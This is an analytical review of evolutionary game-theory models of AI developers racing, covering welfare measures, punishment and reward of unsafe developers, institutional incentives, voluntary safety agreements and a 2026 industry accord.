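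Outsiders can also benefit, for example when a product is worth more to its users than they pay for it. If those extra benefits are as large as the prize and arrive with it, both safe and unsafe success are worth twice as much, and the harm must be twice as large to have the same effect. The harm therefore has to be compared with the whole value of the product, which includes more than the prize.

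In a long race, a modest amount of outside harm removes the case for encouraging risk. At a risk of 0.4 and without monitoring, unsafe work leaves each developer 0.2 per round better off. If a disaster would make outsiders lose more than 0.5 per round, a quarter of what the developer would lose, the expected harm to them outweighs this gain. If outsiders would lose as much as the developer, the group threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Conditional safety also begins to spread at 0.25 in the published model, so developers are no longer too cautious at any level of risk.

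### Earnings per round or in total

The innovation zone in short races also depends on dividing each developer's earnings by the number of rounds. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but win it sooner, so the prize is larger per round though not in total.

Han and colleagues find the highest welfare where unsafe developers are very fast and the risk is low. In the example, if unsafe developers are five times as fast as safe ones (*s* = 5) and there is no risk, two unsafe developers get 5,000 each from the prize in 20 rounds, or 250 per round. Two safe developers also get 5,000 each, but over 100 rounds, or 50 per round, so the fivefold gain comes entirely from the shorter race.

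If developers instead compare total earnings, a short race has these payoffs, again calculated from the model's definitions with half the prize as one unit:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2 · (1 − *p_r*) | 1 − *p_r* |

Safety is now better for the group at any positive risk. Imitation favours safety only if 1 > 3 · (1 − *p_r*), so the dilemma covers risks from 0 to 2/3 whatever the speed advantage, and there is no innovation zone. Including market income and the cost of precautions restores only a tiny innovation zone. In the worked example, two safe developers earn 5,100 each and two unsafe developers earn 5,133 · (1 − *p_r*) each, so the pair does better by being unsafe only when the risk is below about 0.7 per cent.

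Averaging payoffs over rounds is normal in repeated games, where it usually makes no difference because a match lasts equally long whatever the players do. In a race, unsafe players finish early, which raises their average payoff. This is reasonable if another similar race always follows. A developer that finishes after 67 rounds can spend the next 33 on a new product, so its long-run earnings depend on how much it earns per round. The case for averaging is much weaker when the prize can be won only once, such as a lasting lead in human-level AI.

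Totals also have a problem in long races. Market income in the model ends when someone finishes, so faster developers stop selling sooner, whereas real products presumably stay on sale after a breakthrough. With totals and no monitoring, the long-race group threshold in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and it reaches zero when *s* is 2. The average is therefore the better measure when most income comes from the market, and the total is better for a single large prize.

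The group's later experimental game avoids the problem. In the version that Pham and colleagues reproduce from Fernández Domingos and Han, the race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the developer with the most progress gets the prize. Speed affects who gets the prize but not when, so two unsafe developers gain nothing from moving faster together.

Getting the benefits earlier has value, though, and a total leaves that out. Let *d* be the value of finishing at the unsafe pace divided by the value of finishing at the safe pace, before allowing for setbacks. Safety is better for the group in a short race if *p_r* > 1 − 1/*d*. Using the per-round average amounts to setting *d* = *s*, and using the total amounts to setting *d* = 1.

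A discount rate gives a threshold in between. If a round is a month, the example's safe race takes a little over eight years, and unsafe developers finish almost three years sooner. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, finishing sooner makes the prize about 30 per cent more valuable, and the threshold is 0.23. If a round is a week, unsafe developers finish about eight months sooner, the prize is 6 per cent more valuable, and the threshold is 0.06. The per-round average gives 0.33 in both cases. To match that, the discount rate would have to be about 16 per cent a year with monthly rounds and 88 per cent with weekly rounds.

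Discounting suits a company's profits better than public benefits such as lives saved. For public benefits, one can instead count the extra time the product is in use. If a better product will replace it 100 rounds after the safe finishing date, finishing 33 rounds early adds a third to its useful life, and the threshold is 0.25. The same 33 rounds add only 3 per cent if the product will stay in use for 1,000 rounds, and the threshold falls to 0.03.

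### What remains of the zones

With both changes, safety is better for society in a short race if *p_r* > (1 − 1/*d*) / (1 + 2*h*). The table applies this condition to the example.

| Added value of finishing a third sooner | No outside harm | Harm equal to the prize | Harm of ten prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (per-round average) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 30% (100 months, discounted at 10% a year) | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
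| 6% (100 weeks, discounted at 10% a year) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| None (total payoffs) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The imitation threshold changes far less, from 0.78 with per-round averages to 0.67 with totals, and outside harm does not affect it. Every change to the welfare measure therefore preserves the findings that competition in short races spreads unsafe work over a wide range of risks and that this leaves developers worse off at intermediate risks. The innovation zone is far less robust because it requires both a large benefit from finishing early and little harm to outsiders. The advice to promote risk-taking in long races is weaker still, since either shared harm or outside harm can remove the reason for it.

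This also reduces what a regulator of a short race needs to know. If a setback would seriously harm outsiders, or if finishing early adds little value, requiring precautions in a short race is a mistake only when the risk is very low. The group's popular advice to regulate all short races would then be close to right.

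## Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

In their incentives paper, published in *PLoS ONE* in January 2021, Han and colleagues studied whether developers could enforce safe conduct among themselves without a regulator, a question raised in the 2019 agenda. They modelled short races, so the incentives change a developer's speed rather than its income.

### Slowing a rival down or helping it along

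The paper adds two strategies to "always safe" and "always unsafe", a *punisher* and a *rewarder*, which both take precautions in every round. A punisher responds to a rival's unsafe move by reducing the rival's speed by *s_β* and its own by *s_α* from the next round. A rewarder responds to a safe move by raising the rival's speed by *s_β* and reducing its own by *s_α*. (The subscript β is unrelated to the selection strength β.) The effects do not accumulate, so repeated unsafe moves do not slow a rival any further.

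Han and colleagues suggest punishing companies that ignore safety by, for example, reporting their misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to share or collaborate with them. Rewards could be support, shared knowledge or staff exchanges. Reporting a rival probably takes little effort, and it might start an investigation that delays the rival for months. Refusing to collaborate hurts both sides, and the rival loses at most what the collaboration was worth to it. Both punishments depend on seeing what the rival did, which is always possible in the model.

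### When punishment costs as much as it inflicts

Han and colleagues first take the case where *s_α* and *s_β* are equal. If both are at least as large as *s*, the punisher and the unsafe developer come to a complete stop after the first round and nobody ever reaches the goal. The punisher goes on paying for precautions and averages −*c* per round, while the unsafe developer averages 0. Punishers still split the prize when they meet each other, and so do unsafe developers. Punishment therefore risk-dominates unsafe work if

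*B*/(2*W*) + π_SS − *c* > (1 − *p_r*) · [*sB*/(2*W*) + π_UU].

When the prize is large enough that the other terms are negligible, this becomes *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is also the group threshold. Selection then favours punishers over unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. With the worked example's values, the condition is 50 > 77 · (1 − *p_r*), so *p_r* must exceed 0.35.

A punisher averages −1 against an unsafe rival, less than the 0.6 a safe developer would get by letting the rival win. Punishment still succeeds because punishers earn 51 from one another, while unsafe developers earn nothing from punishers.

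With weaker punishment the unsafe developer is still the faster of the two and still wins, but later. The race now lasts *r* = (*W* − *s_α*)/(*s* − *s_α*) rounds, so the prize is worth *B*/*r* per round to the winner, before allowing for the setback. The condition for punishment to risk-dominate unsafe work is

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*),

which is close to 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*s_α*) when the race has many steps. The next table applies the condition to the example, where *s* = 1.5.

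| Speed lost by each side | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Punishment favoured above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | Never | 0.33 |

Han and colleagues write that the condition is easier to meet when *r* is small. This must be a mistake, because the threshold falls as the race gets longer, and their advice to punish as hard as possible follows only if the threshold falls in this way.

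They stress that punishment helps in a race even when it is inefficient, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas it has to reduce the target's payoff much more than the punisher's. The difference is that a punisher that stops its rival from finishing the race deprives it of the whole prize.

The results for partial punishment are less secure, because they depend on averaging payoffs over rounds. Punishment that slows both developers by 1 makes the race three times as long, but the unsafe developer still collects the full 10,000 at the end. If developers compared total earnings instead, punishment that slowed both equally would not deter unsafe work until it was strong enough to stop the race altogether.

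### Safe developers who never punish

Risk dominance compares punishers only with unsafe developers, but the population also contains developers that are always safe and never punish. When there are no unsafe developers, the two kinds of safe developer behave identically and earn the same, so selection favours neither and their numbers drift. Once non-punishers have replaced punishers, unsafe developers can invade again. In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find that the population cycles from "always safe" to "always unsafe", then to punishment, and back to "always safe" by drift.

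The time the population spends at each point of the cycle matters more than the cycle's direction. The figures here are calculated from the paper's payoffs, with its values of *Z* = 100 and β = 0.01. With a setback risk of 0.6 and punishment that stops both sides, a population of only punishers and unsafe developers would be unsafe less than 0.01 per cent of the time. Adding non-punishing safe developers raises this to 99 per cent. A punisher takes over an unsafe population only about once in 12,000 attempts, because it starts out earning −1 while everyone around it earns about 31. A non-punishing safe developer then takes over the punishers about once in 100 attempts, and an unsafe developer takes over the non-punishers about once in 9.

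At a risk of 0.75, the same punishment reduces the unsafe share from 96 to 31 per cent, but this reduction depends on weak selection. With β at 0.1, the population would be unsafe 96 per cent of the time, because a punisher would almost never survive the early losses. The claim that punishment removes the dilemma therefore holds for a contest between two strategies, but not for a population in which developers can be safe without punishing others.

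### Cheap punishment and over-regulation

When punishment costs the punisher much less than its target, it can reverse the result of the race. Apart from the small lead that the unsafe developer gains in the first round, the punisher wins if its remaining speed is greater:

1 − *s_α* > *s* − *s_β*.

If the punisher gives up 0.1 of its speed to cut its rival's by 1, it moves at 0.9 while the unsafe developer moves at 0.5. The punisher wins the whole prize after 111 rounds and has an average payoff of 91.7 per round, compared with 1.4 for its rival. Punishers then earn more against an unsafe rival than the 51 they would get against a safe one, so they no longer need other punishers to do well.

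This mostly solves the problem of non-punishers, because punishers can quickly spread again through a population that has become unsafe. At a risk of 0.6, the population is unsafe only 2 per cent of the time.

But punishers have the same advantage when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2, which is in the innovation zone, unsafe developers average 61.6 each. A lone punisher among them averages 91.7, and its strategy takes over the population about a quarter of the time. Once everyone has adopted it, there are no unsafe developers left to outcompete, and each developer earns 51. The population is then safe but, by the paper's measure, about 17 per cent poorer. Han and colleagues call this *over-regulation*, although no regulator is involved, and note that ordinary social dilemmas do not generally have this problem. Whether the loss is real depends on how welfare is measured, because the innovation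 zone shrinks or disappears when outsiders' losses or total payoffs are counted.

A punisher of this kind also has a motive that has little to do with safety, because it wins by slowing its rival. An unsafe developer that could slow its unsafe rivals on the same terms would move at a speed of 1.4 against their 0.5 and take prizes that it now has to split. Han and colleagues acknowledge that developers may interfere with competitors for bad reasons, such as by cyber-attack, but they let only safe players intervene, and only against unsafe conduct. Punishment works well in the model when it slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little. Such a method would benefit any competitor, which is a reason to want someone neutral to check the accusations.

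### Rewarding safe developers

Two rewarders that meet speed each other up. Each gains *s_β* and pays *s_α*, so both move at 1 + *s_β* − *s_α* and split the prize. An unsafe developer gets no reward and gives none, so it earns the same against a rewarder as against any other safe developer. For a large prize, rewarding risk-dominates unsafe work if

*p_r* > 1 − (1 + *s_β* − *s_α*)/(3*s*).

Rewarding therefore improves on "always safe" only if the recipient gains more speed than the rewarder loses. In the example, a net gain of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. Covering the whole dilemma zone requires a net gain of 2 for any value of *s*, which means safe partners would move three times as fast as a safe developer working alone.

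Free riding is a far greater problem for rewarders than for punishers. A safe developer that accepts help without returning it moves faster than the rewarder and takes the whole prize. If *s_β* is 1, the free rider earns an average of 201 per round, while the rewarder gets only its market income of 1. Non-rewarders therefore replace rewarders almost as soon as rewarders have displaced unsafe developers. Han and colleagues find that rewarders are always rare, but that they act as a catalyst in the population's shift from unsafe to safe development.

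The table compares the two kinds of incentive by the share of time the population is unsafe. The figures are again calculated from the paper's payoffs with β = 0.01, in populations that also include the "always safe" and "always unsafe" strategies. A risk of 0.2 is in the innovation zone, and the other two risks are in the dilemma zone.

| Incentive | Cost *s_α* | Effect *s_β* | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.75 |
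|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| Punishment that stops both sides | 1.5 | 1.5 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 31% |
| Cheap punishment | 0.1 | 1 | 3% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Cheap reward | 0.1 | 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| Costly, very large reward | 1.5 | 3 | Over 99.9% | Over 99% | 20% |

For the same cost and effect, punishment usually suppresses unsafe work better than reward. Han and colleagues identify an exception, a reward with a high cost and an even larger effect, as in the last row. Punishment with the same cost and effect would stop both developers, and so leave the population unsafe 31 per cent of the time at a risk of 0.75, compared with 20 per cent for the reward. Stronger selection widens the gap. With β at 0.1, the population is unsafe 96 per cent of the time under punishment and less than 0.1 per cent under reward. It is hard to see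 what such a reward could be in practice, because it would make a safe developer four times as fast as before, while cutting corners makes it only one and a half times as fast.

Rewards do not cause over-regulation, because they have almost no effect in the innovation zone. Even if rewarders take over, other safe developers soon free ride on them, and unsafe developers then displace the free riders. Han and colleagues count this shift back to unsafe development as the desired outcome. But they define their zones by comparing unsafe developers only with safe ones that do not help each other. With the large reward in the table, a population of rewarders would earn an average of 126 each, about twice what unsafe developers earn at a risk of 0.2. Mutual help would be best for the group, but free riding prevents it.

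Han and colleagues also ran the model with punishers and rewarders in the same population. Punishers act like any other safe developer toward rewarders. They receive rewards without giving any, so they soon replace the rewarders. There is then about as much unsafe work as with punishers alone. Han and colleagues conclude that developers left to themselves are more likely to end up punishing than rewarding. None of these results changes when unsafe work is discovered.

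Because of the risk of over-regulation, they consider rewards the safer choice for policymakers when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. When the danger is clearly high from the start, as with new aircraft or medical products, they recommend strong sanctions. In a later abstract, Han and colleagues propose sanctioning only developers that have pledged to be safe, as another way to avoid over-regulation. Beginning with rewards makes over-regulation less likely but risks leaving unsafe work unchecked. At a risk of 0.6, neither reward in the table makes any noticeable difference, so an industry that relied on them would stay unsafe. Rewards are the cautious choice only if wrongly restraining unsafe work is worse than wrongly allowing it, and that is doubtful where a setback would harm people outside the industry.

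### Institutions with a budget

An outside institution avoids the free-rider problem among developers, because none of them has to give up speed to enforce safety. The institution pays for enforcement instead, and in a separate line of research, Han and others study how it can spend as little as possible. Most of this work uses standard cooperation games rather than AI races.

Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, study an institution that can raise every cooperator's payoff, or lower every defector's, by an amount θ. Let δ be a cooperator's earnings minus a defector's, which is negative in these games and does not depend on how many players cooperate. For the population to cooperate at least a share ω of the time, the incentive must satisfy

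θ ≥ −δ + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / [(*Z* − 1) · β].

The first term cancels the advantage of defecting, and the second overcomes the randomness of imitation. If 100 players can each give up 1 so that another player gains 2, defectors earn 1.02 more than cooperators. With β at 0.1, an incentive of 1.24 secures cooperation 90 per cent of the time, and 1.48 secures it 99 per cent.

The minimum is the same for rewards and punishments, but rewards are expensive for the institution when most players cooperate, and punishments are expensive when most defect. Duong and colleagues therefore let the institution count the cooperators and use whichever incentive is cheaper. If both are equally efficient, it rewards cooperators when they are a minority and otherwise punishes defectors. The researchers prove that this mixture can achieve the same level of cooperation at a lower cost than either incentive alone.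 This approach requires the institution to know exactly how many players are cooperating.

In an AI race, the advantage of being unsafe changes with the number of unsafe developers, so the formula needs adjusting. Long-run shares depend only on *D*, the sum of that advantage over all mixed populations, so the average advantage, *D*/(*Z* − 1), can replace −δ. In the worked example, this average is 20.5 per round at a risk of 0.6 and 3.2 at a risk of 0.75. At a risk of 0.6, a bonus large enough to make imitation favour safety would therefore add about 40 per cent to a safe developer's earnings, and every developer would collect it in every round once the whole industry was safe. A penalty of the same size would cost almost nothing by then, because hardly any developers would be left to punish.

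The incentive needed also depends on the starting point, which the average does not show. The first unsafe developer in a safe industry gains 10.5 per round, so an incentive slightly above that makes defecting unprofitable. The first safe developer in an unsafe industry is 30.5 per round behind, so it needs an incentive about three times as large. In *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models drug companies, restoring compliance within a fixed time also takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it, but there the reason is that recovery is slow when almost nobody complies.

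The cheapest effective incentive may not be the best one for society. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* defines welfare as everyone's payoff minus the institution's spending. If each unit of spending changes a player's payoff by one unit, a reward transfers money from the institution to the player without changing welfare. Each unit spent on punishment lowers welfare by two units, because the player loses one as well. The paper proves that the reward or punishment that maximises welfare is either zero or close to a value given by a simple formula, and that it generally differs from the one that minimises cost or maximises cooperation. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* also finds, in simulations, that reward produces higher welfare than punishment when the two have similar ratios of effect to cost and the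 dilemma is weak.

These comparisons treat a punishment as a pure loss. This assumption fits a delay or a laboratory closure better than a fine, because the institution can spend the money on something else.

Other studies relax some of the assumptions. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) extends the cost calculations to more two-player games and to games in which a group shares a risk. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), the institution divides a fixed budget per player between rewarding players who are willing to join an agreement and rewarding or punishing them according to whether they keep it.

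### Recent models of AI incentives

Few models apply these methods to AI developers. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues write that existing models of AI development neglect social context, including institutional incentives. Their questions for future research include which regulatory arrangements best align companies' goals with safety.

Weak incentives fail in most of the existing models. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates AI companies, users and government regulators that all adapt to one another. When rewards and fines were small, all 64 combinations of starting shares that the researchers tried led to the same non-cooperative outcome. Rewards and fines had to be in balance for companies to produce accurate information, users to adopt it and governments to regulate. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), developers pay a fixed institutional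 penalty for releasing unsafe systems, and if enforcement is weak, unsafe developers survive or even take over. The penalties in both models reduce a developer's payoff rather than its speed. In a short race, even losing all its market income barely deters an unsafe developer, so a fine would have to be large relative to the prize.

*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* raises the same concern about AI companies, which may treat government fines as an acceptable cost of doing business if safety testing is too burdensome. It suggests rewards that need no direct taxpayer funding, such as the vouchers that entitle a drug company to faster review of a future product. This is a closing remark in a study of medicines, and the model was not built for AI. But such a voucher rewards safety with speed, much as the rewarders in the race model do. No competitor has to slow down to provide it, because a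 regulator issues it.

Developers may also recover some of the cost of safety from their customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers an AI provider that sells access to other firms, and assumes that companies maximise profit rather than imitate one another. The firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Subsidies raise this investment further, but the regulator has to fund them. Adding this demand to the race models would reduce the incentive needed in a long race but would do little in a short one.

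## Voluntary commitments and prior agreements

When punishing others does little harm to the punisher, it can suppress unsafe work even where that work would earn developers more. Han and colleagues therefore propose punishing only developers that break a promise to work safely. They released their model as a preprint in April 2021, and *Technology in Society* published it online that December. They compare the idea with *soft law*, such as codes of conduct and professional guidelines, which governments cannot directly enforce. Making the promise is also voluntary in their model, but developers that make it accept a penalty for breaking it.

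### How an agreement works

Before a short race begins, each of the two developers decides whether to sign an agreement to be safe in every round. The agreement holds only if both sign, and signing costs ε per round. A developer that signs and then skips precautions loses *s_β* of its speed from the next round. If its partner imposes the penalty, the partner loses *s_α*. A developer that refuses to sign can work unsafely without being punished.

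| Strategy | Signs? | If both sign | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| PS | Yes | Safe, and punishes a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| AU-in | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| AU-out | No | – | Unsafe |
| AS-out | No | – | Safe |

AS-in and PS sign the agreement and keep it, AU-in signs but breaks it, and AU-out openly refuses to sign. Those who keep the agreement skip safety precautions when racing against a refuser, so they never fall behind one.

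This makes the contest between signatories and refusers very simple. With the worked example's values, a signatory and a refuser both work unsafely when they meet, and each averages 77 · (1 − *p_r*). Two refusers earn the same. Two honest signatories earn 51 − ε. Imitation therefore favours signatories over refusers if

51 − ε > 77 · (1 − *p_r*).

If signing is free, this means a risk above 0.34, the same threshold above which safety benefits the group. Neither developers nor a regulator need to know the risk in advance, because imitation depends on the payoffs that the two kinds of pair receive. A signing cost of 1 per round raises the threshold to 0.35, and a cost of 10 raises it to 0.47.

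The agreement also helps an unsafe industry become safe. With a risk of 0.8 and β = 0.1, a signatory takes over a population of refusers about once in eight attempts, compared with once in ten trillion for a conditionally safe newcomer in an unsafe population. The signatory learns what its rival intends before the race starts, so a refuser cannot get ahead of it in the first round.

### Who displaces whom

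At a risk of 0.2, which lies in the innovation zone, a player who refuses to sign the agreement earns 61.6 among honest signatories, while the signatories earn 51 from one another. Refusers therefore take over the population, and signatories cannot return.

At 0.6, in the dilemma zone, a refuser and a signatory each earn 30.8 when they meet, but two signatories each earn 51, so the signatories' strategy spreads. Cheats are the main threat. As in the model without agreements, developers that never punish (here AS-in) can replace punishers by drift. Cheats then earn 61 against them and take over.

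The outcome depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. Han and colleagues compare *s_α* = 0.3 with *s_α* = 1, keeping *s_β* = 1. At 0.3, a punisher continues at a speed of 0.7 while the cheat drops to 0.5. The punisher wins after 142 rounds with an average payoff of about 72, so punishers soon displace cheats. At 1, the punisher stops completely and the cheat wins after 198 rounds, so punishers cannot invade a population of cheats. Refusers have to replace the cheats first, and signatories can then replace the refusers.

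Han and colleagues report that refusers dominate at low risk, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. They conclude that voluntary agreements lead to the desirable outcome in every zone of a short race. Without agreements, cheap punishment causes over-regulation in much of the innovation zone, and costly punishment leaves development unsafe in much of the dilemma zone.

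The next table shows how often the population works unsafely under the stated rules, with their values of *Z* = 100 and β = 1. Its figures include the signing cost only when both developers sign.

| Punishment | Agreement | Risk 0.2 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (*s_α* = 0.3) | None | 1% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Cheap | Free to sign | 99% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Cheap | Costs 1 per round | Over 99.9% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
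| Costly (*s_α* = 1) | None | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Costly | Free to sign | Over 99.9% | 67% | Under 0.1% |
| Costly | Costs 1 per round | Over 99.9% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

The figures mostly support the claim. When punishing takes little from the punisher's payoff, agreements bring back unsafe work at a risk of 0.2, where developers earn more from it than from safe work. When punishing takes a lot, agreements reduce unsafe work at a risk of 0.6 and almost eliminate it at 0.75.

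Two published results do not fit the stated rules. Han and colleagues find mostly safe work at a risk of 0.75 even without agreements, whereas the table shows almost none if punishment is costly. AS-out's dominance at high risk is also puzzling, because signatories work unsafely against it and risk-dominate it at any risk below about 0.99. Rounding may explain both results. When β is 1 and the risk is 0.75, an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population less than once in 10^100 attempts, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. Neither discrepancy weakens the case for agreements, because AS-out is a safe strategy and, if the table is right, agreements achieve more at 0.75 than Han and colleagues claim.

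### Weak penalties and hidden breaches

Han and colleagues also let an institution punish developers that cheat, so that no developer has to slow down to punish another. They report similar results, except that a smaller penalty works less well in the dilemma zone.

Because the winner takes the whole prize, a small change in the penalty, *s_β*, can change who gets it. If *s_β* is 0.5, a cheat slows to its safe partner's speed but wins because it keeps its half-step lead from the first round. Cheating is then worthwhile at any risk below 0.50. If *s_β* is 0.51, the safe partner overtakes the cheat about halfway through the race and wins.

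The penalty also has to come early. Suppose *s_β* is 1 and the institution discovers the breach only after 50 rounds. The cheat has completed 75 steps by then and covers the other 25 at half a step per round, so it ties with its partner in round 100. If the institution discovers the breach any later, the cheat wins. An audit shortly before a product's release could therefore be too late to deter anyone, unless it can also block the release.

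Some breaches may go undetected. If the institution either catches a cheat after the first round or never does, it must catch enough cheats to make cheating unprofitable. That means about half of them when the risk is near the bottom of the dilemma zone, and about one in six when the risk is 0.6. Above the best-reply threshold of 0.67, it doesn't need to catch any, so a promise with no penalty can be enough.

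### The price of signing

A cost for signing can make the population safer. With costly punishment and a risk of 0.6, the population is unsafe 67 per cent of the time if signing is free, but only 6 per cent if it costs 1 per round. When two cheats meet, both bear the cost of an agreement that neither keeps, so refusers, who avoid this cost, soon replace them. Honest signatories can then replace the refusers.

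The benefit of commitments depends on who bears their cost. Han and colleagues apply the cost to committing itself, which could mean that a developer bears it even if its rival refuses to commit. In that case the population is unsafe about half the time, because signatories spread much less easily among refusers. The figures in the published paper do not give a value for ε, so it is hard to tell how much it affects their results.

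*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) looks more closely at the decision to sign an agreement, using a prisoner's dilemma instead of a race. If both players sign, they share a cost ε, and an institution spends a budget *u* per player on rewarding those who keep the agreement or punishing those who break it. In the main example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

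If the budget is large enough to deter cheating (*u* > 1), a strategy of signing, cooperating with other signatories and defecting otherwise can prevail if

- ε < 2 under punishment
- ε < 2 · (*u* + 1) under reward.

Under punishment, a larger budget does not raise the highest cost players will accept, because those who refuse to sign never face a penalty, however severe. Rewards make both signing and complying more attractive, so with *u* = 2 players will accept a cost of up to 6.

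Han also tried spending part of the budget on rewarding everyone who was willing to sign. This raised cooperation in most cases, and raised it more when the rest of the budget went to punishment. But when too much of the budget went to rewarding signing, players signed and then defected. The comparison assumes that rewards and penalties are equally cost-effective.

### When a developer refuses

Voluntary agreements avoid over-regulation only if refusing to sign does no harm in the innovation zone. Developers respond to their own earnings, so agreements spread where safety benefits developers, which is not always where it benefits society. If a setback harms outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, safety is better for society when the risk of a setback is above 0.11, but imitation favours refusing to sign up to a risk of 0.34. Between those values, a voluntary agreement has almost no effect,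 and the unconditional penalties that Han and colleagues want to avoid could be better.

A developer's refusal to sign also leads an honest signatory to stop taking precautions, so both developers become unsafe. This threat makes signing attractive, but a company that announced it would probably struggle to reassure the public with its pledge.

The problem grows with the number of developers. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work, though they expect the same qualitative results. Agreements would take longer to become established if five developers competed and all five had to sign, so that one refusal cancelled the agreement. With a risk of 0.6, β at 1 and free signing, a signatory takes over a population of refusers about once in four attempts when races have two developers, and about once in 35 when they have five. An agreement among only some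 developers would not solve this, because the signatories would lose the prize to any unsafe developer outside it.

### Ethics pledges without enforcement

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) study pledges that have no penalties. They examine when developers would follow AI ethics guidelines, of which one survey had found at least 84. They were not part of the group that built the race models, but their model uses the same copying rule.

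In this model, 100 researchers work in groups of *N*. Each starts with the same endowment and can give up a fraction *c* of it to follow an ethical norm. If enough members of the group follow the norm, nobody loses anything more. Otherwise, everyone in the group faces a perceived risk *r* of losing a fraction *m* of the endowment. The model does not include a race or a prize for finishing first.

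Following the norm makes a difference to the outcome only if the group would otherwise fall exactly one member short. It therefore pays a researcher to follow it if

(chance of being the deciding member) · *rm* > *c*.

The chance of being the deciding member shrinks as groups grow. If half the group must follow the norm, a researcher in a group of four decides the outcome when exactly one of the other three follows it. The probability of this is at most 44 per cent in a large population. In a group of 20, exactly nine of the other 19 must follow the norm, and the probability is at most 18 per cent. If *rm* is 0.5, following the norm can raise a researcher's payoff only if it costs less than 22 per cent of the endowment in the small group, or 9 per cent in the large one.

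LaCroix and Mohseni find in simulations that researchers are more likely to follow a cooperative norm when groups are small, costs are low and the perceived risk is high. The probability of a loss, *r*, and its size, *m*, affect cooperation only through their product, so a small chance of a large loss can motivate researchers as much as a large chance of a small one. Even when a mix of researchers who do and don't follow the norm is stable, the population may spend most of its time with almost nobody following it.

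They therefore recommend aiming agreements at individual laboratories or professional bodies rather than the whole world, and starting with a few modest requirements. They apply this advice to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which was then in preparation and needed the support of 193 member states. They suggest letting each state decide how to implement it.

The advice on small groups relies on the model's assumption that a group's failure harms only its own members, so that a careful laboratory is safe whatever the others do. This assumption suits a local problem such as poor research conduct. But if one laboratory's failure could harm everyone, dividing the field into small groups would not make any researcher's choice more decisive. LaCroix and Mohseni also recommend voluntary participation, because cooperators could then seek one another out, but their simulations do not test this,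 since they put researchers into groups at random.

They assume that anyone who promises to cooperate does so, which leaves out cheats. In a footnote they acknowledge that cheap signals can be dishonest and that a cost of membership may discourage free riders. Their advice to keep costs low therefore applies to the cost of following the norm. Lowering the cost of signing could attract developers who don't intend to comply.

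### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

| | Han and colleagues' agreement | White House accord |
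|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse? | Either developer, and refusal cancels the agreement | Any company, since the accord is voluntary |
| Who checks? | The partner or an institution, which sees every breach | Auditors |
| What does a breach cost? | A loss of speed from the next round | No set penalty |
| Does it slow signatories down? | Yes, precautions and speed conflict by assumption | Not directly |

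Without a penalty, the agreement in Han and colleagues' model fails through most of the dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.6, with β = 1 and free signing, the population would be unsafe about 99 per cent of the time, and nearly all the unsafe developers would have signed. At risks above 0.67, the agreement would work. Whether the accord's lack of penalties matters therefore depends on how much danger its signatories think unsafe work poses to them.

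Breaking the accord may still have costs that its text does not mention. Han and colleagues note that insurers, funders and government programmes against deceptive business practices can enforce soft law indirectly. In the worked example, a fine that was sure to be imposed would have to be about 7 per cent of the prize to deter cheating at a risk of 0.6, and about a third of the prize near the bottom of the dilemma zone. If auditors caught only half the breaches, the fine would have to be twice as large. Losing some customers over a bad audit would probably not deter cheating in a race for a very large prize.

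The accord also separates safety from speed, which the race model cannot do. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to spend 25 per cent lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. The laboratories undo part of the benefit by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. A common limit on that research as well would lower the chance to 4.1 per cent. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that audits can reduce danger without slowing the race.

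A voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold in that model. Racing laboratories accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas the industry as a whole would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Each laboratory would therefore break the pledge to improve its chance of winning the prize, even though all of them would do better if everyone kept it.

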